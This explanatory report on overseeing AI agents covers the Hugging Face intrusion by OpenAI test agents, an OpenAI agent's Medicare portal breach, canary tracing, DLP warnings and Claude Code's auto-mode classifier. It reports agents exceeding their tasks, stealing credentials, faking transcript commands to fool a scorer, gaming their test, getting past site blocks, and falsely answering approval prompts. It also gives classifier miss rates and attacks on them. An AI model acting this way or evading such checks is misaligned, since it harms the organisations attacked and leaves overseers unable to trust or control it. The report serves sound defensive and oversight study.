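| Person or agent? | An autonomous agent system | Roughly 1,200 agents sharing a message board, of which about 700 took part |
| Which model? | Unknown | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Which operator? | Unknown | OpenAI |
| For what purpose? | Unknown | Probably to learn how a test was scored |

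### A hostile campaign, or an attempt to cheat on a test?

Hugging Face didn't know who operated the agent and didn't claim to know the motive. It described the event as a campaign by an "attacker" and reported it to the police, which was sensible given that somebody was stealing credentials and moving through internal systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* presented the event as one of the first documented cyberattacks led by an AI agent.

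The explanation changed once OpenAI came forward. By 29 July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass ExploitGym. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt corrected that explanation too. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. Their argument goes like this:

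1. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw.
2. Agents with impossible tasks found one another on an improvised message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers.
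3. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.
4. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

The third step was a mistake because OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Hundreds of agents broke into another company because of a false belief about their own test. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its logs, however detailed they were.

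The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group, so the finding does not make the intrusion innocent. They copied private database records and shared them on the message board. OpenAI had not asked for any of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

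### What it took to reach a finding on motive

To get this far, Wijk and colleagues needed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The work took six days on OpenAI's premises and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. A company investigating one employee's agent would have far less to read but would need the same kinds of record.

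The finding is still uncertain, because the agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked commands. Those that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would be harder to spot. The transcripts also leave out nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. Those agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The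 first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. It and the investigators agreed on the seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI could redact the report, though Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

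The explanation is still more convincing than the idea that the agents were stealing answers, because it accounts for why agents that could already calculate the flags kept going. The agents' messages also agree with their private reasoning, which they had less reason to disguise than their commands because they seemed not to expect a scorer to read it. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive. One of the main organisers, for example, hoped to find a route from Hugging Face to the machines that ran the test programs.

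OpenAI had all these records before the intrusion became public, and it had reason to look at them because the agents' traffic had caused an outage on 4 July in the internal store they fetched software from. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but recognising a known incident afterwards doesn't show how often the safeguards would flag ordinary work.

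### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine, as part of an internal evaluation. The agent went to a Medicare website that publishes aggregate statistics. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way past the restrictions.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. These are the main events in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

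| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gains access (18 June in universal time, the date most reports give) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | The agency's staff read the email in a daily check |
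| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and another four to report it. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first, but the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

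The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Official descriptions of the agent's other activity are less consistent. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shortly beforehand. But in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the contact with that institute and two other bodies as apparently "entirely normal". Both accounts can be true of the data obtained, since a failed attempt yields only public information, but trying to get non-public data is hardly normal use.

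The public record doesn't establish whether Services Australia's monitoring detected anything in June, since neither the published timeline nor the reports of the hearing include a statement from the agency on whether there was an alert. Nobody appears to have acted on one, because the agency's investigation began with OpenAI's email and its staff needed several days to confirm that the vulnerability existed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. But he was speaking for OpenAI and had no obvious way of knowing what the agency's tools had recorded.

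The agency evidently had some records, because in September its staff went through their logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted. By then they knew the date and what to look for. In June, a few refused requests and some odd traffic on a public website would have been easy to overlook.

Services Australia also had to rely on OpenAI to learn the agent's purpose. The original request makes it fairly clear that the agent exceeded its task, but the portal's logs alone would be equally consistent with access by a spy or a curious student.

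Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement, but a warning still depends on the operator noticing the problem and choosing to report it.

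### Tracing an agent through marked content

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a victim to start the search. They first released the paper in May and later revised it to discuss Hugging Face. Their method relies on most capable agents using a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The vendor sees the account and the text sent to the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere. If the agent reads a marker on the victim's system and passes it to the model, the marker will appear in both sets of records.

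An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would place the marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The body would note the time and ask each vendor to search its logs from a short period around then for matching sessions. The vendor would return a ranked list of those sessions or deal with the account itself.

The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. In the tests, the search recovered every such code that reached the model. But the agent's software may drop the code before it reaches the model, for example when summarising a web page. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also rewrite everything the agent reads before sending it to the vendor.

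For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are features of meaning or style, such as an angry caller or a certain page layout. Each is common, so the method relies on a secret combination. If $K$ is the set of features planted and $D$ the set that the vendor's classifier detects in a session, the session matches when

$$|D \cap K| \geq m$$

where $m$ is the minimum number of features required. Raising $m$ reduces false matches but misses more of the right sessions.

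The researchers tested this on synthetic chat conversations, on ordinary web pages, and with an agent attempting fifteen purpose-built hacking challenges. These are the results with five planted features and a threshold of three for conversations and four for the others:

| Setting | Recall | Recall after general rephrasing | Recall after targeted rewriting | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
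| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knows every feature the authority might use and rewrites each one it finds. This nearly defeats the method in conversations, where a feature may appear only once. An operator could go further and discard everything that contains enough of the possible features, but at stricter settings this would throw away 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages. An agent that ignored this much of its input would be of little use for most purposes.

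The false-positive rates are high for a search through a vendor's logs. If 10,000 sessions were active in the period and only one was the right match, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches, and a rate of 10.6% about 1,060. With nine planted features and a threshold of six, the rate for conversations falls to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but recall drops to 79%. Such a list of matches could guide an investigator, but it would not justify suspending the top-ranked account.

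The recall figures may also be somewhat too high. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find features in. The false-positive rate for the hacking challenges is based on only 150 sessions.

No vendor took part in the tests, which used openly available models and the researchers' own session data in place of a vendor's logs. In practice, the vendor would have to keep the text of sessions, link it to accounts, run the classifiers and answer requests honestly. A victim who doesn't know which vendor is involved would need every vendor to cooperate. The method does not work against an operator who runs a model on their own machines.

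A plain reference code might have worked at Hugging Face. Some agents tried to erase parts of their own transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that any succeeded. Hugging Face would have needed to place the code before shutting the agents out, and OpenAI would have needed to include internal tests in its search. The Medicare agent listed the portal's files, so the distinctive name of a decoy file could have appeared in OpenAI's records. Someone at the agency would still have had to notice that an intruder had seen the file.

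A company can do something similar without a vendor if it stores what its agents read, as Uber does. It could add a file for an invented customer, with a unique reference number, to the 400 customer files and search its agents' records for that number after the files leave. A match would show that the text had reached an agent, but not how, since the employee might have opened the file by hand and pasted it into a prompt.

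## Blocking, warning and asking for a reason when employees move data

A company often has to respond to an upload before it knows who started it or why. Its data loss prevention (DLP) tool can record the upload, warn the employee, ask for a reason or block the upload. Microsoft Purview, the data security software that includes Insider Risk Management, has a setting for each response.

### One customer list and four responses

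Suppose the sales employee uses Microsoft's browser, Edge, to upload a customer list to an outside storage service. The company has a rule about customer data and has restricted that service. What happens next depends on the setting:

| Setting | The upload | What the employee sees | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | Goes through | Nothing | A log entry and usually an alert |
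| Audit with a notification (a "policy tip") | Goes through | A message that the file conflicts with company policy | A log entry and usually an alert |
| Block with override | Stops until the employee overrides the block | A warning and, if the company wants one, a request for a reason | A log entry, an alert and the reason |
| Block | Fails | A message that the company doesn't allow the upload | A log entry and an alert |

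An employee who overrides the block can pick a reason from a list. Microsoft's default list includes "My manager has approved this action", which a thief can choose as easily as an honest employee. But the company can ask the manager, and a false claim would be better evidence of intent than anything in an ordinary log entry. Employees can also answer that the files aren't sensitive, which helps the company find and correct rules that trigger wrongly.

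Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* gives an example of how a company might combine the settings. If a document contains fewer than five pieces of personal data and stays inside the company, the employee only sees a tip. If it contains more than five, Purview blocks internal sharing unless the employee gives a business reason. If someone shares the same document outside the company, Purview blocks it and allows no override. These rules depend on the amount of data and the destination, so Purview can apply them without judging the employee's intent.

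The settings have gaps. Employees can turn off simple tips in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, although messages about blocks still appear. The upload restriction works in Edge, but it works in Chrome and Firefox only with Microsoft's extension. If the company blocks only a list of named services, an employee can upload the customer list to a service that isn't on it. The company could instead allow only approved services, but that would wrongly block uploads to every new client's file portal.

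A block may also fail. In an April forum post, *DLP Endpoint Policy “Block with override” not enforcing restriction*, Jain (2026) describes uploads that went through without a block or a request for a reason, although the policy required both. This is one customer's unconfirmed report, but a company can easily check its own policy with a test file.

Purview's optional "just-in-time protection" can interrupt work before the software has found anything wrong. According to Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, it stops a new file from leaving the laptop until the software has checked it, if a blocking rule covers the way the file is being moved. An employee who writes a report on a train without an internet connection might therefore be unable to copy it to a USB drive for a colleague.

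### When a risk score chooses the response

Adaptive Protection connects these settings to the behavioural scores in Insider Risk Management. Purview gives some employees a risk level of minor, moderate or elevated, and DLP rules can treat each level differently.

Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes a quick setup that covers everyone in the company. An employee reaches the elevated risk level after three high-severity sequences of activity, where one sequence might be downloading, renaming and then sending out files. The new data loss prevention (DLP) policies start in a test mode that blocks nothing, so the company can first see whom they would have affected. Once the company enforces the policies, Purview blocks transfers that match the DLP rule if the employee is at the elevated level, and only records them if the employee is at a lower level.

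Suppose the sales employee is leaving and hands accounts to three successors in one week. Each handover produces a high-severity sequence, so the employee reaches the elevated risk level. The next day, they try to email a contract to a waiting customer. The email is ordinary, but Purview blocks it because the handovers were wrongly scored as risky.

The level lasts seven days by default, and a company can choose anything from five to 30 days. If the employee meets the criteria again in that time, the level lasts longer. It normally ends early if an analyst reviews the case and dismisses the alert, so an honest employee may have to wait for that review.

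In the earlier example of 44 departing employees with identical scores, four were stealing files and 40 were preparing handovers. If all 44 stayed at the elevated level for a week, the 40 honest employees would spend a combined 280 days under restrictions. If analysts cleared each of them within a day, that total would fall to 40 days.

Quick setup also creates a rule that would block employees at the elevated level from Office 365 applications. The rule starts in report-only mode, and a company should be very reluctant to switch it on, because a wrong score could stop nearly all of someone's office work. Purview also has a much gentler response, which is to keep copies for 120 days when an employee at the elevated level deletes files from company storage. This does no harm to honest employees and lets the company recover from sabotage, but it does nothing about copies that have left the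 company.

When it launched Adaptive Protection, Microsoft (2023) claimed that companies could protect more data "while still maintaining workplace productivity". The product's documentation explains how to reduce the number of employees assigned a risk level, but doesn't say how often the levels are wrong or how much legitimate work the blocks stop.

### When is a block worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how sure a company needs to be before it blocks something. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $L$ the loss that a block would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping legitimate work. On average, allowing the action costs $pL$ and blocking it costs $(1-p)C$. Blocking is therefore better when

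$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L+C}$$

Suppose a wrong block costs $40, perhaps an hour of an employee's time. If the harmful action would cost $50,000, the threshold is 40/50,040, or about 0.08%. If it would cost $500, the threshold is 40/540, or about 7.4%.

Here $p$ is the precision of the alerts that trigger the block. The example detector in the first section had a precision of about 0.9%, with nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. If each harmful action costs $50,000, blocking on every alert would save $450,000 a day and cost $40,000, even though more than 99% of the blocks would be wrong. If each harmful action costs $500, blocking would save $4,500 a day for the same $40,000.

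These results depend on several assumptions:

- the company knows $p$, $L$ and $C$ reasonably well;
- a block always prevents the loss, and stopping a harmful action costs nothing;
- each block costs the same, however many the employee has already had;
- the company cares only about average costs, and not about who bears them.

The last two are especially doubtful. An average is the same whether 40 employees are blocked once each or one employee, who may be about to miss a deadline, is blocked 40 times.

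The benefit also shrinks if people switch to a route that the company doesn't monitor, such as a personal phone. If a share $q$ of harmful transfers would leave that way after a block, the prevented loss falls to $(1-q)L$ and the threshold rises to

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-q)L+C}$$

Honest employees may switch too, as Canale and Soulis expect, perhaps to a less secure device. The last row of this table assumes that such workarounds add $60 to the average cost of a wrong block:

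| After a block | Threshold if $L$ is $50,000 | Threshold if $L$ is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds another route | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| Half of harmful transfers take another route | 0.16% | 14% |
| Nine in ten take another route | 0.8% | 44% |
| Nine in ten do, and honest workarounds add $60 | 2.0% | 67% |

For the smaller loss, blocking goes from being sensible even at a fairly low probability of harm to being sensible only when the action is probably harmful. The company would need to know how people respond to a block to choose between these rows.

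A warning with an override disrupts honest employees much less than a block, but it stops fewer harmful transfers. Suppose a warning takes $0.50 of an employee's time and stops 10% of harmful transfers, each of which would cause a $500 loss. Warning is then better than only recording the transfer when $p$, the probability that a transfer is harmful, is above about 1%, and blocking is better than warning when $p$ is above about 8%. If the warning stops half of the harmful transfers, these thresholds become 0.2% and 14%.

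A warning probably stops a larger share of accidental leaks than of deliberate theft. Someone who attached the wrong spreadsheet may be grateful for the warning, while someone who wants to take the customer list to a competitor will probably just choose a reason and continue.

### The compliance budget

Employees' patience with security measures is limited. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that people weigh the benefits of complying against the drawbacks, including those they expect. The "budget" is the amount of effort employees will make before their compliance declines.

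*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides about this research, adds that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that perceived burden accumulates across tasks. Someone who has already spent the morning on a password reset and a slow encrypted connection may therefore respond poorly to a ten-second DLP prompt. In the decision rule, $C$ would rise with each interruption, including those from other security tools.

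The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews are weak evidence for it. The budget also has no unit, so it is hard to test. A researcher can explain almost any broken rule afterwards by saying the employee's budget had run out.

### Shadow security

The evidence that employees work around obstacles is stronger. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with US and UK employees of one multinational company. The employees worked in departments including customer service, finance and IT. The researchers use "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they think they can't follow the official ones.

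| What employees reported | Number, of 118 |
|---|---|
| Actively protecting sensitive information | 108 |
| A security mechanism blocking their main task | 53 |
| Using an unapproved method in response to such a block | 43 |
| The secure method making their work slower | 47 |
| Staff using a colleague's account because access took too long to arrange | 13 |

One employee had learned to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so it would get through the company's filter. Another copied files to an unencrypted USB drive because it was quicker, then deleted them from the drive. Both knew security mattered, but the second may have thought the deletion gave more protection than it did. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such home-made measures can create a false sense of security.

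The borrowed accounts also put the wrong name in the company's logs, even without an AI agent.

The 43 out of 53 are people who remembered working around a block at least once. They may have accepted many other blocks, so the figure doesn't mean that 81% of blocks lead to a workaround. The company recruited volunteers through its newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. But some participants may have kept quiet about breaking rules, even though the company promised not to identify them.

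The research also partly supports strict controls. Kirlappos and colleagues concede that a hard technical block may prevent shadow security from developing, although they expect it to alienate employees. Some tricks from 2014 would also no longer work. For example, Purview can recognise a Word or Excel file even if the employee changes its extension.

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) had already used 126 interviews to examine why employees break security rules. The main reason was that employees thought the rules conflicted with productive work, and a survey of 1,256 employees supported this. The 2014 paper takes its list of reasons from an earlier analysis of its own interviews, apparently the 2013 one, so the two sets of interviews probably overlap and the survey is more useful as a separate check. *Productive security* (2016) surveyed employees at a large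 multinational about realistic scenarios and found important differences between groups, so a prompt that suits the finance department might work badly in sales.

### What interviews can't measure

This research makes it likely that blocks and prompts have hidden drawbacks, but it doesn't measure the effect of a DLP warning. The interviewers didn't test how many employees cancel an upload after seeing one. In the 2014 study, they spoke to each person only once, so the results can't show whether people pay less attention to the twentieth warning than to the first. A company can't get the 10% or 50% in the decision rule from this research.

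It could measure that share itself in a trial of two or three months, randomly assigning employees to audit only, a policy tip or a request for a reason, and excluding data too sensitive to include. It would compare how many flagged uploads employees cancelled, how many stated reasons were true, and whether cancelled files later left by another route. Comparing the first weeks with the last would show whether attention had declined.

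The company would need nearly 700 flagged uploads in each group of such a trial to tell a cancellation rate of 15% from one of 10% with reasonable reliability. It would need more if a few employees made most of the uploads.

Purview's logs would help, but the company should first check how they record overrides. In *What is Enforcement mode in Activity Explorer*, Afsar_Shariff (2025) reports overriding a test block on an email but not finding the log value "WarnAndBypass", which appeared in other entries. Counting only that value could miss some overrides and make the warnings look more effective than they are.

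### Losses that nobody can reverse

The main argument for blocking despite these drawbacks is that some losses are permanent. Once a competitor has the customer list, the company can warn its customers or sue, but it can't make the list secret again. An alert the next morning is too late. Even a policy tip can come too late, because Purview checks files in Microsoft's online storage periodically and may show the tip after the recipient has opened a shared file.

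This is a good reason to set $L$ high and act before the transfer. It also explains why Uber filters credentials out of prompts before its agents send them. But if an employee shares a file with the wrong colleague, the company can usually withdraw access, so $L$ is only the damage done before it does.

A permanent loss doesn't justify blocking everything, though. If a leak would cost $40 million and a wrong block costs $40, the threshold for blocking is a one-in-a-million chance of a leak. A company with 100,000 legitimate transfers a day would then block nearly all of them, at a cost of about $4 million a day. No detector in the earlier sections has a false-positive rate known precisely enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a much smaller one. The company would do better to reduce what it can lose, for example by letting employees export only the customer records they need,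 or to have a second person confirm the few transfers that could ruin it.

Blocking legitimate work can also cause permanent losses. If a block makes the sales employee miss the deadline for a $10,000 contract, $C$ is $10,000. With $L$ at $50,000, the threshold rises to about 17%. A block without an override should therefore come with a way to reach someone quickly.

### When the warning appears in front of an agent

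All of this assumes that the person who started the transfer sees the warning. If the sales employee has asked a browser agent to send the customer list to a client, only the agent may see it. The agent could click "My manager has approved this action" because that choice lets it finish the task. The log would then contain a false statement under the employee's name.

Microsoft's list of the details recorded when a file is copied to a USB drive includes the user and the application that made the copy, but no field for whether a person or an agent answered a prompt asking for a reason. A stated reason is therefore good evidence of what the employee wanted only if the company can show that the employee gave it.

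An agent that works through a script may not trigger a warning, because Purview's upload restriction applies to browsers. The company could restrict Python's access to protected files. Microsoft says such a restriction applies whether a person or the application itself tries to open a file. But it would also stop every harmless Python script that needs those files, including scripts that behave the same way as an agent.

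Agents may also respond to a block by trying again. Programs that synchronise files already do this, and Microsoft warns that they can produce endless notifications. An employee who came back to 50 warnings would have little reason to read them all. Purview can stop the notifications by moving the blocked file to another folder. An agent might instead look for a different route, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its download.

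If the agent uses the employee's account, three suspicious sequences by the agent could lead Adaptive Protection to give the employee the elevated risk level, and Purview would then block the employee's own work for a week.

Giving agents their own identities avoids some of this confusion. Purview can assign risk levels to agents as well as people, and its DLP rules can cover agents in Agent 365. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* lists only two actions for these agents, block and audit, so an agent can't invent a reason for an override. The agent also can't explain why a transfer failed, because these agents are "unaware of DLP block actions". Microsoft tells administrators to send alerts to the agent's owner, but the owner may be someone in IT, while the person who asked for the transfer is in sales and knows only that the task failed.

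Administrators also have to include each agent in the right policies. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* warns that an agent outside the insider-risk policies produces no risk signal, even if it sends data out after a prompt injection. Purview has no DLP controls for some products, and Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* includes Anthropic's Claude Enterprise agents among them. It advises companies to rely on detection where such gaps exist and accept the remaining risk, but this helps little if the loss is permanent.

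A better warning would go to the employee who assigned the task, through a channel the agent can't control, such as an app on the employee's phone. It would show the files, the destination and the agent's name, and the log would record who answered. This would still interrupt the employee, so the company should ask once about all 400 files instead of once per file.

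## Approval prompts and automatic approval for coding agents

Coding agents usually ask for approval at each step. If a developer tells an agent to remove some old files, for example, it shows the command it plans to run and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Other set-ups ask less often. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's work folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because such a change could loosen the agent's own permissions.

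### What an approval establishes

A recorded approval shows that the agent's software requested permission and received it. If a person approved the action, they had a chance to stop it, but the record doesn't show that they understood it.

The prompt often contains only the command, whose effect can depend on where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which developers use to delete temporary files. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" means, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A developer would see the same prompt in both cases.

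The danger can also lie in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

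Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from an agent doing office tasks.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55%) | 110 (92%) | 57% | 16.3 seconds |
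| The exact details of the action | 52 (43%) | 108 (90%) | 68% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 (33%) | 105 (88%) | 77% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 (24%) | 103 (86%) | 82% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but it doubled the time per decision, and even with the best prompt, people still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. The last design's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

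*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real incidents and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information about what the command would do. In another 80, users had switched on automatic approval of everything. These reports don't show how often approvals go wrong, because people don't usually report the uneventful ones.

### How people respond to the fiftieth prompt

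Claude Code users approve 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

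Some developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true rates of inattention are probably higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

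Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests with the simplest prompt. But they only had to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to get something else done, which is closer to ordinary work. They weren't working on their own code, though, so they had less reason to protect it. The fall after 50 prompts may also partly reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly see more prompts.

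Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For those users, automatic review adds a check where there was none.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, gives the decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes it as the normal starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through roughly these steps:

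1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or company has set. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script.
2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends the rest, including most commands and web requests, to the classifier. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, the same model considers the action again and reasons through it. It checks a list of forbidden actions, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised this action.

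The last check is whether the user's request authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

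A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. That approval normally covers one action. A user can also say "don't push", and the classifier will then block code uploads it would otherwise allow. A fixed rule is safer, because the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long session.

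The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision and a prompt injection can't reach it directly. Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Without them, however, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. Uber's ADR uses both the agent's explanations and the contents it retrieves.

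If the 400 customer files were in the project folder, an agent could read all of them without review. The classifier would normally check any attempt by the agent to send them out, which might stop an agent that had overreached or followed a prompt injection. A dishonest employee could easily avoid this check by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. An employee preparing an honest handover might have to do the same, unless the company had listed the storage service as trusted.

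After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. Agents may still try another route to the same result, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user can also review a blocked action and allow the agent to retry it. When nobody was present to ask, the first version of auto mode ended the run at either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude now continues without the blocked action.

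### False blocks and missed actions

Anthropic's engineering account gives error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
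| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could be from about 8% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

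In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

The original figures come from a version of the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has additional rules about sharing data. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks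 in a set Apollo had withheld.

The August announcement gives no new false-positive rate. A stricter classifier can catch more dangerous actions by blocking more actions of every kind, so the 89% and the original 0.4% may not describe the same version.

### A session of 200 actions

If the 0.4% rate applies to a session with 200 harmless actions, the expected number of false blocks is

$$200 \times 0.004 = 0.8$$

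Asking about every action would produce 200 prompts. People spent 16.3 seconds on the simplest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, and at that rate the user would need 54 minutes to answer them all. A practised developer would click faster, but probably with less thought. A false block in auto mode usually doesn't interrupt the user, because the agent tries something else.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Manual mode doesn't ask before every action either, since it lets the agent read files in the project. Anthropic doesn't say whether its sample of 10,000 actions included those that never reach the classifier. If it excluded them, and only 50 of the 200 actions needed review, the expected number of false blocks would be 0.2.

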